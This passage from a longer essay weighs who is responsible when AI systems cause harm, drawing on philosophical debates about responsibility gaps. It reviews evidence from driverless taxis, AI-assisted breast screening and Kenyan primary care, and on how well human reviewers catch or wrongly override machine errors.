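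The argument from choice is harder to apply to the careful director. The man with the rifle is to blame because he had no good reason to endanger anyone, but the director expected the program to miss a third as many bleeds as her doctors did, which was an excellent reason to accept the risk. If blame for a result depends on having taken an unreasonable risk, the argument does not show that she is to blame.

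Those who see little reason to worry can accept this. Peter Königs argued in 2022 that believers in responsibility gaps need to say more clearly when these gaps occur and why anyone should worry about them. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller pointed out in 2016 that well-built bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame. Society tolerates this if the builders took all reasonable precautions, and Simpson and Müller think it can treat AI the same way. On their view, the man's death was a terrible accident, and looking for a culprit would be a mistake.

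Defenders of the gap can reply that, unlike a bridge, the program was doing a person's job. A doctor who overlooked such a large bleed would have been negligent, so it is natural to feel that somebody should answer for the program's failure. But we would blame the doctor for being careless, and the program was not careless, because it cannot take care. The accident view therefore seems right so far for the hospital. It is less convincing for Sparrow's bomber, if a machine could really kill prisoners for reasons of its own.

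Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object on more practical grounds that engineers and courts know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI. Simpson and Müller want failures to be as rare as is technologically feasible, which could leave technical experts to set the standard. Courts have become less willing to let the medical profession alone decide what counts as negligence, partly because its opinion can reflect its own interests.

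### The person nearest the machine

A different complaint is that people blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can protect a machine by absorbing the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Designers, managers, regulators and operators share control over an automated system, but after an accident, reporters and officials tend to concentrate on the operator, whose mistakes are the easiest to see. The operator therefore gets more blame than their share of control would justify.

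One of her main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots of an Airbus give instructions to a computer, which normally blocks any that would make the plane stall. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. On this flight, ice crystals clogged the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without those sensors, so the pilots had to take control, without the usual protection against stalling. As alarms sounded, one of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled back on his stick, raising the nose, and the plane began to stall.

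Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. The plane was above 30,000 feet, so the pilots had room to recover, but they had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots mainly monitor the automatic systems. One pushed his stick forward while the other pulled his back, and neither could feel what the other was doing. The angle of the wings, which should have been about 3 degrees, reached 41. The computer rejected this reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action seemed to cause the stall. The plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

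French investigators named several causes, including the crew's response, their training and how the aircraft's systems gave feedback. American news reports emphasised the pilots' role. CNN explained only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Under American rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, and an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had not failed, so responsibility fell on the pilots.

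But the pilots did make the fatal mistake, and Elish agrees that they should have had enough time and knowledge to correct it. She claims they got more than their share of the blame, but it is hard to say how much more without some way of measuring control. She also describes an opposite case, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The *New York Times* blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story came out. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the first days after a highly publicised accident. Her argument rests on a few well-known accidents, and experiments on whom people blame can test it more directly.

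At the hospital, the doctor who signed the discharge form is most likely to be blamed. He could have asked to see the scan, but the hospital had arranged his work so that he would not have to. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) likewise warns that blame tends to fall on the nearest operator unless an organisation explicitly says who is responsible for what.

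### Welcoming a gap, or filling it

John Danaher suggested in 2016 that when a robot does harm, victims want someone punished, but there may be nobody who deserves it. He called this a retribution gap. It could lead people to punish an innocent scapegoat, though he saw that it might also help those who want society to rely less on retribution.

Danaher (2022) later argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap when a choice is tragic, meaning that every option leaves a genuine moral claim unmet. For instance, two patients may both need the last intensive-care bed. The doctor who has to choose can pretend that the answer was obvious, choose and live with it, or pass the choice to a colleague, who then carries the burden. If she passes it to a machine, nobody has to carry the burden, provided that the rest of us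 do not look for a person to blame.

But somebody still has to tell the machine how to choose, or at least approve how it chooses. Danaher's defenders could reply that setting a rule for strangers in advance is less painful than choosing between two people in front of you. That is probably true, but it eases the burden of the choice more than it removes anyone's responsibility. The argument also does not cover the missed bleed, because nobody in that case had to sacrifice one patient for another.

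Other philosophers want to fill the responsibility gap. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for whatever a military robot does, which they call a "blank check". Such a promise might oblige a general to resign or face punishment. But it cannot make her guilty of what the robot did, just as paying for a window her son broke doesn't mean a mother broke it. Maximilian Kiener rejected the blank check in 2022 and made a more modest proposal. He argued that people can make themselves answerable for harm done by AI just by saying so, as patients can permit an operation just by consenting. Being answerable means owing the victims an explanation.

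More recently, Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that many people are answerable for harms without having agreed to be. His example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but we would think him callous if he shrugged the death off as bad luck. He owes the parents some acknowledgement, even if it is only that he did his best and failed. Kiener concludes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. If the lorry drives itself, that could include the engineers, the testers, the designers of the display and the user. So Kiener thinks AI leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few.

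Matthias could reply that this changes the subject. He asked whom it is fair to hold responsible, which for him includes blame, and Kiener agrees that it may be fair to blame nobody. Still, Kiener's proposal would give the widow something she could reasonably want. But if forty people owe her an explanation, each may leave it to the others, so the hospital should decide in advance who will speak to her.

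### Do people have the control that the argument requires?

Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant argued in 2024 that the gap argument sets too high a standard for human beings by treating them as responsible only for what they understand and control. Cognitive science suggests that people often have little insight into why they act and less control over their behaviour than they suppose, yet we still hold them responsible. So if a lack of insight and control creates a gap, that gap existed before AI.

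In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position.

The obvious reply is that the difference is one of degree. A doctor may not know exactly why she judged a scan to be clear, but she could have looked again, and she can respond to criticism of how she reads scans. The director had no comparable control over a scan that nobody looked at. Vallor and Vierkant accept that AI can make the problem worse. But they favour theories on which we hold people responsible partly to help them learn to act better, which does not require them to have perfect insight or control. They think the real gap is that a program is not vulnerable to the people it harms, whereas a doctor who meets the widow is vulnerable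 to her anger and may feel ashamed.

### Agents without owners

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. There may be nobody left to hold responsible. They compare the agent to a ship whose owner is abroad or hides behind shell companies. Under maritime law, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. Similarly, a court might seize an agent's money or halt its software. Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that can be separated, so a society could make an agent subject to sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

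Taking legal action against the agent itself, as courts do when they arrest a ship, might get victims paid. But a ship is valuable and in one place, whereas an agent might have no money and many copies. Companies might also give their riskiest work to such agents. And arresting a ship does not show that anyone deserves blame. Philosophers who deny that there is a responsibility gap would ask who released an agent that could outlive its owner.

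### Whether foreseeing the kind of failure is enough for blame

People could agree about what happened at the hospital and still disagree about whether the director is to blame for the man's death, because she knew that the program would miss about 10 bleeds in 1,000 but not that metal streaks could make it miss one. For Matthias, knowing the rate is not enough to put her at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci come closer to saying that it is. They think that a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable system can be to blame if it kills innocent civilians, and so can a car company's manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on public roads.

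Foreseeing a rate of failure cannot be enough to make the director blameworthy. If she had refused the program, she would have foreseen that her doctors would miss about 30 bleeds in 1,000, so she would have been to blame whatever she did. It matters more whether the risk was reasonable given the alternatives, which is also how Baron and Hershey would judge her decision.

But the risk can rise for some patients even when the average result is good. The man with the implant would almost certainly have been safer with a doctor. Simpson and Müller require that a new technology minimise the risk to each person as well as the total, so the director should have asked which patients might do worse. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, makes a similar point about what people should do before they decide. She imagines someone choosing whether to adopt an animal unseen, knowing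 only that a program has classified it as probably a dog. The program has an excellent record, but only because every wolf in its training pictures was standing in snow. A responsible person would ask what reason there is to trust the program's answer about this animal. If the director never asked the same question about unusual patients, she was careless, even though nobody had thought of metal streaks in particular.

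Responsibility also depends on who else knew about the hazard. Kroll and colleagues point out that disasters that look like freak accidents have often involved well-known hazards. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal might fail. Failures that nobody could have foreseen are probably rarer in real life than in philosophers' examples. Before declaring a responsibility gap at the hospital, an inquiry should find out whether an engineer at the supplier had seen the program perform poorly with metal.

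### Whether compensation can take the place of blame

Suppose the inquiry finds that nobody was careless, and the hospital pays the widow compensation. Matthias notes that society already handles some accidents this way, sharing the cost through insurance and taxes when no one is at fault. People who regard the man's death as an accident may think compensation is enough, perhaps with an honest explanation. Sparrow could not say the same about the surrendering soldiers, because he thinks respect for them requires someone to answer for killing them.

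Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that compensation is generally enough. Blaming someone also shows victims that what happened to them was wrong, supports shared standards and discourages people from repeating the harmful act. A rich company can easily afford to pay for the harm it does. Liability law deals mainly with provable harm, so an engineer who takes a dangerous shortcut may pay nothing if nobody gets hurt.

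These are good reasons not to let people buy their way out of blame they deserve, but they do not make anyone deserve blame. The hospital would only add an injustice if it tried to show that it took the death seriously by dismissing the doctor who signed the form. If nobody was careless, the widow is owed money and a meeting at which the director tells her what went wrong and what the hospital has changed. If the supplier had known about the problem with metal and kept quiet, she could rightly demand more.

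## Error rates measured when AI is put to work

Real figures comparing human and AI error are hard to get, because somebody has to count the errors of people and machines doing the same job in the same conditions. The director had a good reason to let a program clear head scans, since it missed a third as many bleeds as her doctors did, but that figure was hypothetical. The bail study could only simulate what would have happened if judges had followed the program. Researchers now have good figures from real use for driverless taxis and breast screening, and useful but less conclusive ones for primary care.

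### Driverless taxis

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The driving is fully handed over to the software, although remote staff can give a car extra information in an unusual situation. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver and had been in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. The company puts the rate for human drivers at 3.77, so its cars had 82% fewer such crashes, or about 841 fewer over the whole distance. Both rates include crashes that were another driver's fault.

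To calculate the human benchmark rate, Waymo's researchers start with police records from the counties where the cars run, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the areas where the cars drive most. They then raise the result, because Americans don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, while federal rules require Waymo to report all of its own. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, uses this method. The 32% is a national estimate and may not fit these cities. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

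The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes of the kind reported to police per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two such crashes there.

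### Why the two figures differ

Waymo's 82% and the institute's 68% differ mainly because Waymo's figure covers only crashes that injured someone, while the institute's also includes crashes that only damaged vehicles. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer. The table gives injury crashes per million miles, with Waymo's rate first and the human rate second.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Company's figures, to June 2026 | Insurance institute's figures, 2021–24 |
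|---|---|---|
| All cities studied | 0.67 and 3.77 (82% fewer) | 0.28 and 1.49 (81% fewer) |
| Phoenix | 0.56 and 1.95 (71% fewer) | 0.25 and 1.33 (81% fewer) |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 and 2.49 (65% fewer) | 0.39 and 1.73 (77% fewer) |
| San Francisco | 0.67 and 6.71 (90% fewer) | 0.31 and 1.27 (76% fewer) |

The percentages are similar, but the underlying rates differ because the two teams dealt with unreported crashes in opposite ways. Waymo added an estimate of them to the human total. Teoh and colleagues left the human total alone and removed minor crashes from the self-driving total. They read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. For instance, they assumed that nobody would have called the police if someone complained of pain but left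 the scene. Because such different methods produced nearly the same reduction, neither method is likely to have created it.

The San Francisco result also depends on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. The institute used drivers from the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Crashes are generally more common in dense areas, so the institute's figure of 35% for all crashes in San Francisco is probably too low.

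The institute's study still depends on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies for the descriptions of crashes, which they may word in their own favor. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify which vehicle hit the other based on such descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car hit the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only 7.

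Jang used the recorded points of contact to work out how often driverless cars do the hitting in rear-end crashes. Among the more serious of these crashes, driverless cars hit the car in front only about 12 times for every 100 times that another car hit them from behind. In rear-end crashes between two human drivers, the numbers are equal, because each crash involves one car that hits and one that is hit. This helps explain why rear-end crashes with injuries have fallen by only 48% in Waymo's data, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections, since even a driver careful enough to avoid hitting the car in front can do little about the car behind. Abrupt braking could also invite such crashes, but Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than into the back of human-driven ones. With only 13 such crashes, that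 difference could be due to chance.

Part of the fall in injuries comes from empty cars rather than better driving. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the institute's crashes had nobody inside to hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo's best response is that crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% rarer. Airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and the figure involves no correction for unreported crashes either, so it is perhaps the most convincing of the company's results.

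It is too early to draw conclusions about deaths. The institute's data include no fatal crash involving a driverless Waymo car, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the same distance. Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a reliable estimate.

The benchmark is also an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, but the risk to a sober and attentive driver would fall by less if they took one instead of driving. The results cover only one company, and the institute's president, David Harkey, said in WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026) that there was not yet enough information to draw broad conclusions about self-driving vehicles.

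### Cars that drive while a person watches

Many ordinary cars can now steer and control their speed on a highway while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. Engineers call this partial automation, and it is a form of oversight. So far, crash records show little sign that this is the safest arrangement, even though it combines a machine's steady attention with a person's judgement.

Another study from the institute, *Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024), compared Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation in 17 American states and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Nissans with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking ran into the car in front 49% less often than those without these features, and Nissans with partial automation did so 62% less often (IIHS, 2024). But the apparent benefit of partial automation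 was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for it, so something else about these cars or their owners must have been responsible. The difference was greatest in the dark, and the cars with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights. BMW's system had no significant effect on how often cars drifted out of their lane and crashed.

She could not tell whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and the newest cars in her study were from 2019, so later systems might do better. The institute has not seen it yet. Jessica Jermakian, who leads its vehicle research, says in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that its data show no benefit from this kind of technology, and that drivers are more likely to be distracted when they use it. Harkey was more hopeful, telling WTOP News that partial automation can make driving safer, but he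 also worried about distraction. NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, looked into two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford cars in hands-free mode ran into stationary vehicles at highway speed and people died. (Courts have begun to decide who must pay for crashes involving driver assistance.)

Features that act only in an emergency have a much better record. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) describes a study of General Motors cars by the company and the University of Michigan. Cars with automatic emergency braking were in 57% fewer injury crashes, and those with lane keep assist were in 14% fewer.

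So safety does not simply rise or fall with how much people delegate. Drivers with automatic emergency braking still have a reason to pay attention, while nobody in a Waymo taxi needs to. Partial automation does the driving but leaves a person to monitor it, which, as Bainbridge noted, people cannot keep up for long. Her argument is a plausible explanation, but these studies do not isolate that cause, since Waymo's cars also have expensive sensors and drive only where the company has chosen to operate.

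### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and two radiologists normally read each one. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI. The AI program marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the program's role was mainly advisory, but its score determined which women got a second reader.

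*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Interval cancers, the study's main outcome, are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no more screenings are due. Readers missed some that were visible on the mammogram, while others appeared later.

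The group screened with AI had 82 interval cancers, compared with 93 in the group screened without it. That is 12% fewer, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Because this range includes zero difference, the trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

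The researchers had designed the study to test whether reading with AI was at least not much worse than reading without it. They decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The worst end of the range was an 18% increase, just inside that limit, so they could call AI reading non-inferior. An increase of that size would mean about three more interval cancers for every 10,000 women.

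A hospital might accept "not much worse" because the AI saves work for breast radiologists, who are scarce. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in their reading. Grove and Meehl counted a tie in the formula's favour for much the same reason.

The trial did find a clear improvement in sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening detected, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms.

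Sensitivity rose substantially even though interval cancers barely fell. The percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer came to light between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been noticed within two years. Some of these women will presumably benefit from earlier treatment. Others may have had slow-growing cancers that would never have troubled them, in which case they were treated unnecessarily. We cannot work out from the interval cancers how many women are in each group.

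The researchers had public and charitable funding, and random assignment makes it unlikely that a hidden difference like Nissan's headlights explains the results. But the trial measured the AI's overall effect, so wrong AI prompts could have misled radiologists in some cases even though the average results were good.

### An AI check on clinicians in Kenya

Much of Kenya's primary care comes from clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and often see patients without a doctor to consult. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that checks clinical officers' work but leaves every decision to them. As an officer types notes, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o reads them in the background. The tool shows a green light if it finds no problem, a yellow light with advice, or a red light with a warning that the officer must acknowledge.

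*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared officers with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors reviewed patients' records and found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. When the clinics phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

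Many of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which both had an interest in the result. Judging errors from written notes is also a problem, because the tool comments on those notes. An officer reminded to write down a child's breathing rate will look more careful, even if the child gets the same treatment as before.

In a later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and analysed data from 9,347 of their patients. A panel of Kenyan family doctors rated the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan.

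The main outcome, however, was treatment failure within 14 days. This included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care unexpectedly, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others.

Once the researchers adjusted for which clinic and officer each patient saw, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have made no difference.

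The plain percentages favour one side and the adjusted figure the other, which can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the group without AI. In an invented example, treatment without AI fails for 4% of patients at a clinic with sicker patients and 1% at another, and AI lowers these rates to 3% and 0.8%. If 80% of the AI group but only 20% of the other group attend the first clinic, the overall failure rate is about 2.6% with AI and 1.6% without, even though AI helps at both clinics.

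### Fewer errors without better outcomes

Better decisions did not lead to measurably better health, possibly because the trial was too small. Agweyu and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, a very large effect. If the tool reduces failures by 23%, a trial of this size would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the reduction. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference.

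Another reason is that most errors in primary care do little harm, since most coughs and fevers clear up whatever the clinician decides. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 patients get a wrong diagnosis, and that the error causes treatment to fail for 6 of them. Treatment fails for another 14 patients for unrelated reasons, such as not taking their medicine. A tool that prevents 16% of the wrong diagnoses would then prevent about one of the 20 failures, lowering the failure rate from 2% to 1.9%.

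The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only about 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. Specific decisions, such as whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotic treatment, did not measurably improve. This makes it more likely that some of the improvement was in the notes rather than the care.

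A wrong diagnosis that does no harm is still an error, though preventing it is worth less than preventing a harmful one. But the tool costs only about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower with it. It may also be most useful in rare cases, which a two-week study might miss when it averages over thousands of colds. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR she would have sent home a baby with a stuffy nose if a yellow light from the tool had not prompted her to listen to his heart. He had a heart defect. This one case can't establish how often the tool helps in this way.

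### How far these results generalise

The evidence is strongest where the task is narrow and the outcome is easy to recognise. Waymo's figures cover city streets without freeways or snow, and identifying an airbag deployment takes no expert judgement. A radiologist reading a screening mammogram is looking for one disease, and many missed cancers are found within two years. A clinical officer may see almost any illness, and researchers have found it hardest to show that AI benefits patients in that setting. The trial with clinical officers tested a model from 2025, and newer ones may give better advice.

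In many delegated decisions, people can't count an AI's errors as they can in driving, or use them to correct it. An employer who rejects an applicant never finds out how well she would have done the job, and a government may wait ten years to learn whether a policy worked. Good results on the road are therefore weak evidence of how well AI makes such decisions.

The available figures may also make the technology look safer than it is, because companies choose whether to publish them. Cruise, a rival of Waymo, stopped running driverless taxis in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes by Cruise's driverless cars, but could not calculate a crash rate because they did not have the mileage. They recommend that the government require every operator to report its mileage each month.

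## Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Waymo's error rate is for a machine that works alone. Hospitals, banks and courts usually have a person check what the machine produces, and some laws require it. Whether this check reduces errors depends on how often the machine is wrong and how well the reviewer can tell its wrong results from its right ones.

Let *e* be the share of cases that the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of the machine's correct results that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review removes c × e of the errors and adds f × (1 − e) new ones, so it lowers the total only if

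c × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose a reviewer corrects 30% of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct results. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases.

| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Errors the reviewer corrects | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 16 | 156 |
| 8% | 80 | 24 | 18 | 74 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

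The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but when the machine is more accurate, she has fewer errors to correct and more correct results that she might wrongly override. With these rates, review adds more errors than it removes once the machine's error rate falls below 6.25%. A more accurate machine therefore needs a reviewer who is better at telling errors from correct results. If the machine errs 1% of the time, for example, she would have to wrongly override no more than about 3 in every 1,000 correct results, instead of 20, for review to help.

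This sum gives every error the same weight. In the last row, the reviewer corrects 3 errors and adds about 20. Her review is still worthwhile if a machine error does at least seven times as much harm as a wrong override. That is probably true if her wrong overrides are unnecessary second scans for patients the tool correctly cleared, but not if she dismisses bleeds it correctly flagged.

### People and machines together

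Researchers speak of complementarity when a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for it in 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' g, which divides a difference in average performance by the typical spread of the scores. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.39 to −0.07, so the loss was small but unlikely to be due to chance.

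People working with AI did much better than people working alone, by 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). This comparison is the more useful one where law or ethics rules out leaving the decision entirely to AI. In many experiments, though, the AI would have done even better alone.

The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding people lowered its performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and the AI 73%. People using the AI were right only 69% of the time, so they rejected more correct answers than wrong ones. When the task was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and the AI again 73%, but together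 they reached 90%. The AI was wrong about 27 birds in every 100 and people using it were wrong about only 10, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors, or 63%, and more if they also overrode any correct answers.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, reviewers will struggle most with tasks the machine now does better than they do, which are also the tasks its owners will most want to use it for.

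These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before current models, and nearly all left the final decision to a person. But newer studies have not overturned the result. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, described in Medical Economics, found that doctors working with medical AI did no better than the AI alone.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 people recruited online on 1,886 questions, ranging from graduate-level science to recognising deception in a conversation. On the 952 questions in the main test, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The researchers then used the people's answer when the model seemed unsure, which raised accuracy to 69.3%. The study was far too small to distinguish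 this gain of 0.4 percentage points from chance.

The volunteers were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of all the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have been right on 77.8%. The reverse was true on about 28%. The difficulty was telling these cases apart, and the model's stated confidence did not help much, because it was often as high when the model was wrong as when it was right. Experts working with a stronger model might do better or worse than these volunteers.

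### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Researchers can measure how often people catch a machine's errors by inserting the errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors who took part had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors had access to the original recommendations, while the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

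Doctors with the original advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of the participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

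The 14-point difference overstates the harm from wrong advice in one respect. Every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the difference includes both the damage done by wrong advice and the loss of the help that correct advice would have given. Separating the two would have required a third group without AI.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compares the same breast-screening readers with and without AI. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms unaided, then examined them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen a set on which the tool made many mistakes, including 14 cancers that it failed to mark. On those 14, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, or from about 10 cancers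 to between 5 and 6. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce so large a difference.

Eye tracking showed that the readers looked at slightly fewer spots per second in these cases, 0.44 instead of 0.47. This is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's theory that people give less attention to whatever the machine is handling. But the change is small compared with the drop in detection, so readers probably also looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them.

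On another 14 mammograms, all of healthy women, the tool raised a false alarm. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these unaided and 39% with the tool, so they did not simply do what it suggested. Perhaps they had become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, which would explain both results. The study cannot exclude this, because everyone read without the tool first. However, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers' eye movements changed only on the mammograms that the tool got wrong, which is one piece of evidence against this explanation.

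Experience gives some protection against the machine's mistakes. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

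These figures show how people respond to a wrong suggestion, not how much harm a tool does in practice. Suppose a tool marks 90 of every 100 cancers and misses 10. If readers find only four of those 10, instead of the seven they would have found unaided, they miss three more. They still find more cancers overall if the tool helps them find at least four more among the other 90. This may well have happened in the Swedish screening trial, where radiologists using AI found more cancers overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) also found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which is efficient as long as the tool marks the right areas.

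### Doctors who ignore good advice

People can also trust a machine too little, and the same person can make both mistakes. Kenyan clinical officers, for example, fully followed only about a fifth of the advice behind their tool's red warnings. In the inequality, trusting too much lowers *c* because errors get through, and trusting too little raises *f* because the reviewer discards correct results.

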